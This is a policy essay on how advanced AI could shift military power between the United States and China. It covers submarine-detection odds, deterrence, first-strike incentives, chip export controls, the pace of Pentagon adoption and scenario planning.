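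Chris Brose, the president of the weapons company Anduril, thinks falling behind in AI would be more dangerous than falling behind in missiles. The United States could have closed a real missile gap by building faster. But Brose argues that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because its rival would keep using its better models to build even better ones. Thiessen (2026) quotes him in a Washington Post column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, to support continuing at full speed. Brose has a commercial interest in the race because Anduril sells AI-driven weapons. His argument is the self-reinforcing case in Sytsma's model, but so far the gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed. This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of the narrowing happened before AI did much of the research.

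AI progress may be harder to measure than missiles are to count. In 1949, American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect a breakthrough in AI. A state could therefore gain a large lead in secret, or spend heavily to match a rival's lead that didn't exist.

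### Finding every submarine

Dominance is hardest to achieve over a state with nuclear weapons. Such a state can destroy its enemy's cities with a few surviving submarines, even after losing its army and air force. To escape that threat, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly every weapon before the other side can fire. Better AI models might help the attacker find them, for example by improving the sensors that detect submarines.

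Suppose the defender has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has the same chance p of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is p¹⁰.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 |

The returns from better detection stay low until detection is almost perfect, and then they climb steeply. Raising a navy's detection rate from 50% to 80% would be a huge achievement, but it would add only 11 percentage points to the chance of complete success. Raising it from 90% to 99% would add about 55 points.

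The returns look different when measured by how often the search fails. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% cuts the failure rate tenfold, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.9%, but the second step adds only 0.9 percentage points. If each generation of technology reduced failures tenfold, the chance of success would follow an S-shaped curve. Even one such reduction could be very expensive. Under the scaling law that Fogelson and colleagues use for illustration, cutting a model's error tenfold takes about three million times the training compute. A new kind of sensor might reduce search failures tenfold for far less money, if the ocean's background noise allows.

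The 35% in the table assumes that each submarine is found or missed independently. A single new sensor that made the whole ocean transparent, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, might instead reveal every submarine or none. If it had a 90% chance of working, the attacker would have a 90% chance of finding all ten submarines, rather than 35%, but also a 10% chance of missing all ten and facing the entire fleet.

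The attacker must also sink each submarine it finds. If it finds each one 99% of the time and sinks those it finds 95% of the time, its chance of eliminating all ten falls from 90% to 54%. The defender can lower the odds further by building more submarines. With 20, a 99% chance of finding each gives an 82% chance of finding them all. Most large nuclear powers also keep weapons on land, including on mobile launchers. If an attacker had to find 100 launchers and found each 99% of the time, it would find them all only 37% of the time.

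### Would deterrence still hold?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects advanced AI to provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a nuclear rival nor a perfect defence against missiles. The attacker would have to coordinate an immensely complex operation that it could never test under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with a massive economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a well-prepared nuclear rival.

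Those who expect dominance can reply that neither the strike nor the defence has to be perfect if the attacker has both. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of the ten submarines, and each survivor fires 16 missiles. If an interceptor stops a missile 90% of the time and the attacker fires three at each missile, one missile in 1,000 gets through. The chance that any missile from the fleet reaches its target is then about one in 600. Aschenbrenner's robot factories, which could supply thousands of interceptors per missile, are meant to make such a defence affordable. Cyberattacks on the enemy's command system could reduce the risk further.

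That calculation holds only if failures are independent. If one decoy design could fool every interceptor, firing three at each missile would help no more than firing one. Suppose the attacker's leaders thought there was a 5% chance that some undiscovered flaw would ruin the plan. The risk of nuclear retaliation would then be about 5%, some 30 times the calculated figure. Better models could use simulations to search for flaws, but a simulation leaves out whatever its designers don't know. The possibility of such flaws is the strongest part of Fearon's case, because it applies even to an attacker with excellent sensors and unlimited factories.

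His argument is less convincing if the lead becomes enormous. His examples of possible defenses assume that the defender can understand the threat in time to respond. A state whose rival had made decades of progress in a few years might not know which of its own systems were vulnerable. Nobody has observed a lead of that size, so there is little historical evidence on whether decoys and unpredictable movements would still be enough.

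A leader might also fail to use its advantage while it lasts. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for only four years, as Asia Society notes, and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, had proposed a preventive attack. A lead in AI might end the same way unless the leader is willing to threaten or attack every state that tries to catch up.

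Getting close to dominance could itself endanger the leader. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not a disarming strike is possible. If a state thought its rival would soon be able to find all its submarines, it might attack first or sabotage the rival's AI project. For example, improving detection from 80% to 90% would still leave the leader with a 65% chance of missing at least one submarine, and the leader could be less safe than before if the improvement frightened the other side into keeping its missiles ready to launch on shorter notice.

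Subnuclear dominance would require much less. A state could sink an enemy's surface fleet or shut down its power grid without finding any of its submarines, if the enemy chose not to respond with nuclear weapons. The same state could go further against countries that have no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on their behalf.

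## What does the shape of the returns imply for policy?

A state that fears its rival will soon dominate it has a reason to attack first. How strong that reason is depends on how the state expects its rival's power to grow as AI improves. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with two states. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either try to cripple the leader's AI or wait.

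If the leader gains power gradually, the weaker state has little reason to attack. A war would probably harm it more than the leader's modest advantage would, and it has time to respond in other ways. If the leader is about to gain decisive power suddenly, waiting could harm the weaker state more than a war would. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is useful for more than defence.

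### When would a first strike make sense?

The weaker state also has to know which case it is in and believe that an attack would work. Suppose the leader's AI will cost it 10 points if gains come gradually and 100 if they come abruptly. An attack costs 30, including retaliation, and prevents the loss only if it succeeds. If p is the chance of abrupt gains and s is the chance that an attack succeeds, attacking pays when

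s × (10 + 90p) > 30.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Attacking pays if the chance of abrupt gains is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 31% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 40% | 72% |
| 30% or less | Never |

Even a state certain that its rival is about to leap ahead should not attack if the attack is unlikely to stop the rival. The leader can make an attack less likely to succeed by keeping copies of its models in several protected data centres. An attack might also delay the leader by only a few months, which would count as success only if the weaker state could use the time to catch up.

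The chance of abrupt gains is even harder to estimate because, as Pruet and colleagues warn, outsiders might find it almost impossible to see an advance made inside a small data centre. A state may then rely on what its rival's officials say. Under an executive order, the US Commerce Department now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". This is unlikely to reassure Chinese planners, even if they dismiss it as branding.

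Pruet and colleagues don't work out what their third case, "spiky" AI, would mean for the two states. The implications probably depend on which capability spikes. If a state's rival suddenly becomes much better at hacking, the state can disconnect its most important systems and repair its software, which would do it less harm than a war. It has fewer good options if the rival is about to find all of the state's submarines. Several capabilities may also spike at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so the first developer to cross one threshold may be the first to cross many. A rival could then treat a leap in hacking as a warning of leaps in other capabilities.

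### What does a chip ban buy?

The United States has tried to slow China's AI by restricting exports of the chips used to train and run models. The value of that delay depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose the restrictions keep China exactly one year behind, so that it always lacks the gains from the latest year of progress. If every year adds 10 points of security value, the American lead stays at 10. If the yearly gains shrink from 40 to 20, 10 and then 5, the lead is only 5 by the fourth year. If the yearly gains grow from 5 to 40, the lead also grows from 5 to 40. If a new ability appears only at some threshold of capability, the United States has that ability to itself for a year.

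CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* sets out a case for widening the American lead in computing power as far as possible. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But China doesn't need to match the American total if it can gather enough chips in one laboratory. The largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips at the time of the projection, and China's total would fill 46 clusters of that size. If a single model needs a million chips by 2030, the same total would fill only four clusters. CSIS therefore expects chip controls to matter much more in the long run than at first.

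Lennart Heim, a RAND researcher, adds that chips also limit how widely a state can use its models. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, he says that a developer with ten times its competitor's compute essentially has ten times as many AI "employees". This advantage strengthens the case for chip controls now that models spend more compute on reasoning. But ten times as many AI employees won't do ten times as much useful work if they are waiting for experiments, or if a force has more targets than missiles.

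The case for seeking the largest possible lead holds only if developers keep getting better models from more compute and the best models give a state much more power than slightly older ones. Rivals must also be unable to close the gap by stealing models, training on their outputs or making their own chips.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) challenges the first two of these assumptions. It argued in February that progress had slowed and that leading models were becoming hard to tell apart. If superintelligence was not near, strict controls would mainly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese suppliers replace them. The Chinese company Zhipu had already built a model that was good at coding using only Chinese chips.

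Later results, such as two models' success on AISI's hardest simulated network, have made the claim of a plateau outdated. They don't prove that superintelligence is near, and Brookings could still be right about chip controls if better models add little military power. But Brookings also overlooks spiky AI, which is much better at some tasks than others. A model that can break into power grids is a reason to restrict chips even if it never becomes superintelligent.

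The value of controls also depends on when an important threshold arrives. Suppose controls keep China a year behind for five years but also push it to build a chip industry that closes the gap afterwards. The controls would be very valuable if the threshold arrived in the third year, but possibly counterproductive if it arrived in the eighth.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raises a different objection, that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint because smugglers can evade export controls and developers can improve models with better algorithms. Chatham House proposes also checking who uses frontier models through the cloud and for what purpose, since a rival would find it harder to evade several kinds of control at once. These checks would need allies' cooperation and would not cover models that anyone can download.

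### The rules in late 2026

American policy falls between these positions. Since January, the government has considered, case by case, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Brookings reports that the conditions include checks to prevent military use and a cap on exports to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers. The United States also collects a 25% tariff on the chips.

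China has been at least as restrictive. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing limited imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed chips to China and has not explained why. Beijing's caution suggests that it values self-reliance highly, though several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

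The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, covers chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives remote access to a lot of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau wants to stop these companies training and running models that could help to develop weapons or support cyber-espionage. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

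The rule's threshold is low. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. That is less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster, so the rule covers far more than the training of frontier models. A threshold this low makes most sense if ordinary use of good models also has security value.

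The rule also requires licences to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt from this requirement. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

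Congress may go further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one measure would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the restrictions on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, with three chip measures in it, on 8 December. Selling the older chip while banning the newer one is a reasonable compromise if access to the best chips matters most, but less so if the number of chips matters more, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

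### New models or better-prepared forces?

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats delay as the greater risk. It calls for getting the latest models to users within 30 days of public release and makes this a main criterion for buying them. This policy makes sense only if the newest model is much more useful than the last one, the model is what limits the force's performance, and mistakes do little harm or are easy to notice.

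Cyber operations come closest to meeting these conditions. At the rate of progress AISI estimated in February, a unit that receives each model 30 days after its release can complete tasks about 86% as long as those the newest model can complete, compared with 17% for a unit that waits a year. Even a year's wait may make almost no difference to a staff that writes supply reports.

Thirty days is also a short time for testing. To be 95% confident that a system makes a serious mistake less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without one. That is 100 trials a day, which is easy if software can check the answers but very hard if each trial needs aircraft and a crew. The Pentagon's cuts to its testing office made this harder. The Pentagon could still have both speed and safety by releasing new models quickly for office work and keeping older, tested ones for weapons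 until trials of the new models are complete.

The case for spending instead on training, data, munitions and testing rests on the claim that something other than the model limits what the military can do. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it, and that even abundant AI is no use to a military that can't absorb it.

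Private companies will also improve their models whether or not the Pentagon pays them to. Pruet and colleagues put private American investment in AI above $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies spent several times that on infrastructure in 2025. Nobody else will pay for the Pentagon's test ranges or train its drone crews. Public money therefore probably makes more difference when spent on ranges and training than on models, except where a government needs early access to an unreleased model or a version trained on its classified data.

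However, cutting spending on models would not pay for many missiles. The Pentagon's four AI contracts of 2025 were worth up to $800 million in total, about 3% of the cost of the major munitions used in seven weeks against Iran. The harder choices are about people's time. If a new model arrives every two months and a unit spends two weeks testing it and learning its faults, the unit loses 12 weeks a year. Skipping every other model would save six weeks.

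### Planning for several futures

Governments have to choose policies before they know which assumptions about AI are right. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects AI's influence on geopolitics to depend on how the technology develops. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman propose a way to plan for this uncertainty in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain limited and uneven, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds, five of which appear below.

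| AI progress | Copying | China | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them and consider a crash programme |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect its lead and slow down if safety requires it |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep racing, but prepare its networks and infrastructure for attack |
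| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences and spread American systems abroad |
| Limited and uneven | Hard | Racing | Fund steady research, robotics and manufacturing |

The value of export controls also depends on why copying is easy. They can still delay China if it relies on stolen models or on training with American models' outputs, but they become almost useless if it can make enough good chips itself.

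Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to choose the future they consider most likely and then test their policies against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP. Suppose a crash programme to build the best model would gain 100 points if power came abruptly but lose 20 if it came gradually, while training and testing would gain 30 either way. The crash programme has the higher average if the chance of power coming abruptly is above about 42%. A government that puts the chance at 20% should choose training and testing, but it would be 70 points worse off if power did come abruptly. It could reduce that loss cheaply by protecting its models from theft and planning how to take over data centres in an emergency.

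The method exposes hidden assumptions, but its first question is about how capable AI becomes, not how much military power it brings. A defence ministry would therefore need to add a fourth question about whether its own forces can use what the laboratories produce. A state's choices can also change which future occurs. For example, Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence first.

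### What could governments measure?

Pruet and colleagues propose two measures of a country's AI resources. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing tokens, or other useful output, from models of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is the time from a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose until that power is available.

The second measure could matter more in a short crisis. Suppose one country has nine units of computing power but needs 90 days to redirect them, while its rival has one unit and needs 10 days. The first country's total output wouldn't catch up until day 100. In a six-week war, its nine units would add nothing to what its armed forces already had.

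A government could measure its own latency by holding drills with cloud companies, but estimating a rival's would be much harder. CSIS expects China to hide its strengths and weaknesses, perhaps by building large clusters at industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity. It thinks the United States might discover major advances one to two years late. Both measures cover only the supply of AI, not what armed forces achieve with it.

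Armed forces could measure what better models add by repeating the same military task with each new model, while keeping the crew's experience, the sensors and the time limit the same. Testers would need to keep old models available for retesting. They should score partial success as well as complete success, so that steady progress doesn't look like a jump. A second set of trials could let the opposing team change its tactics, to find out how much of the gain remains.

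Such trials need to be large. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 350 attempts with each model, though fewer if both models face the same problems. A successful run on AISI's hardest network typically cost $168, and at that price 350 attempts would cost about $59,000. An exercise with a human staff that could run three attempts a day would take almost four months, so armed forces might be able to detect only large differences. They would also need results from at least four or five generations of models to tell a steady rise from an S-shaped curve.

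Publishing the results could also affect the two-state problem. If a nervous rival believed evidence of gradual gains, it might conclude that it has time to respond. Evidence of a sudden jump could frighten it into acting. A government would therefore have to decide whether to publish the trials' results before it knew what they were.
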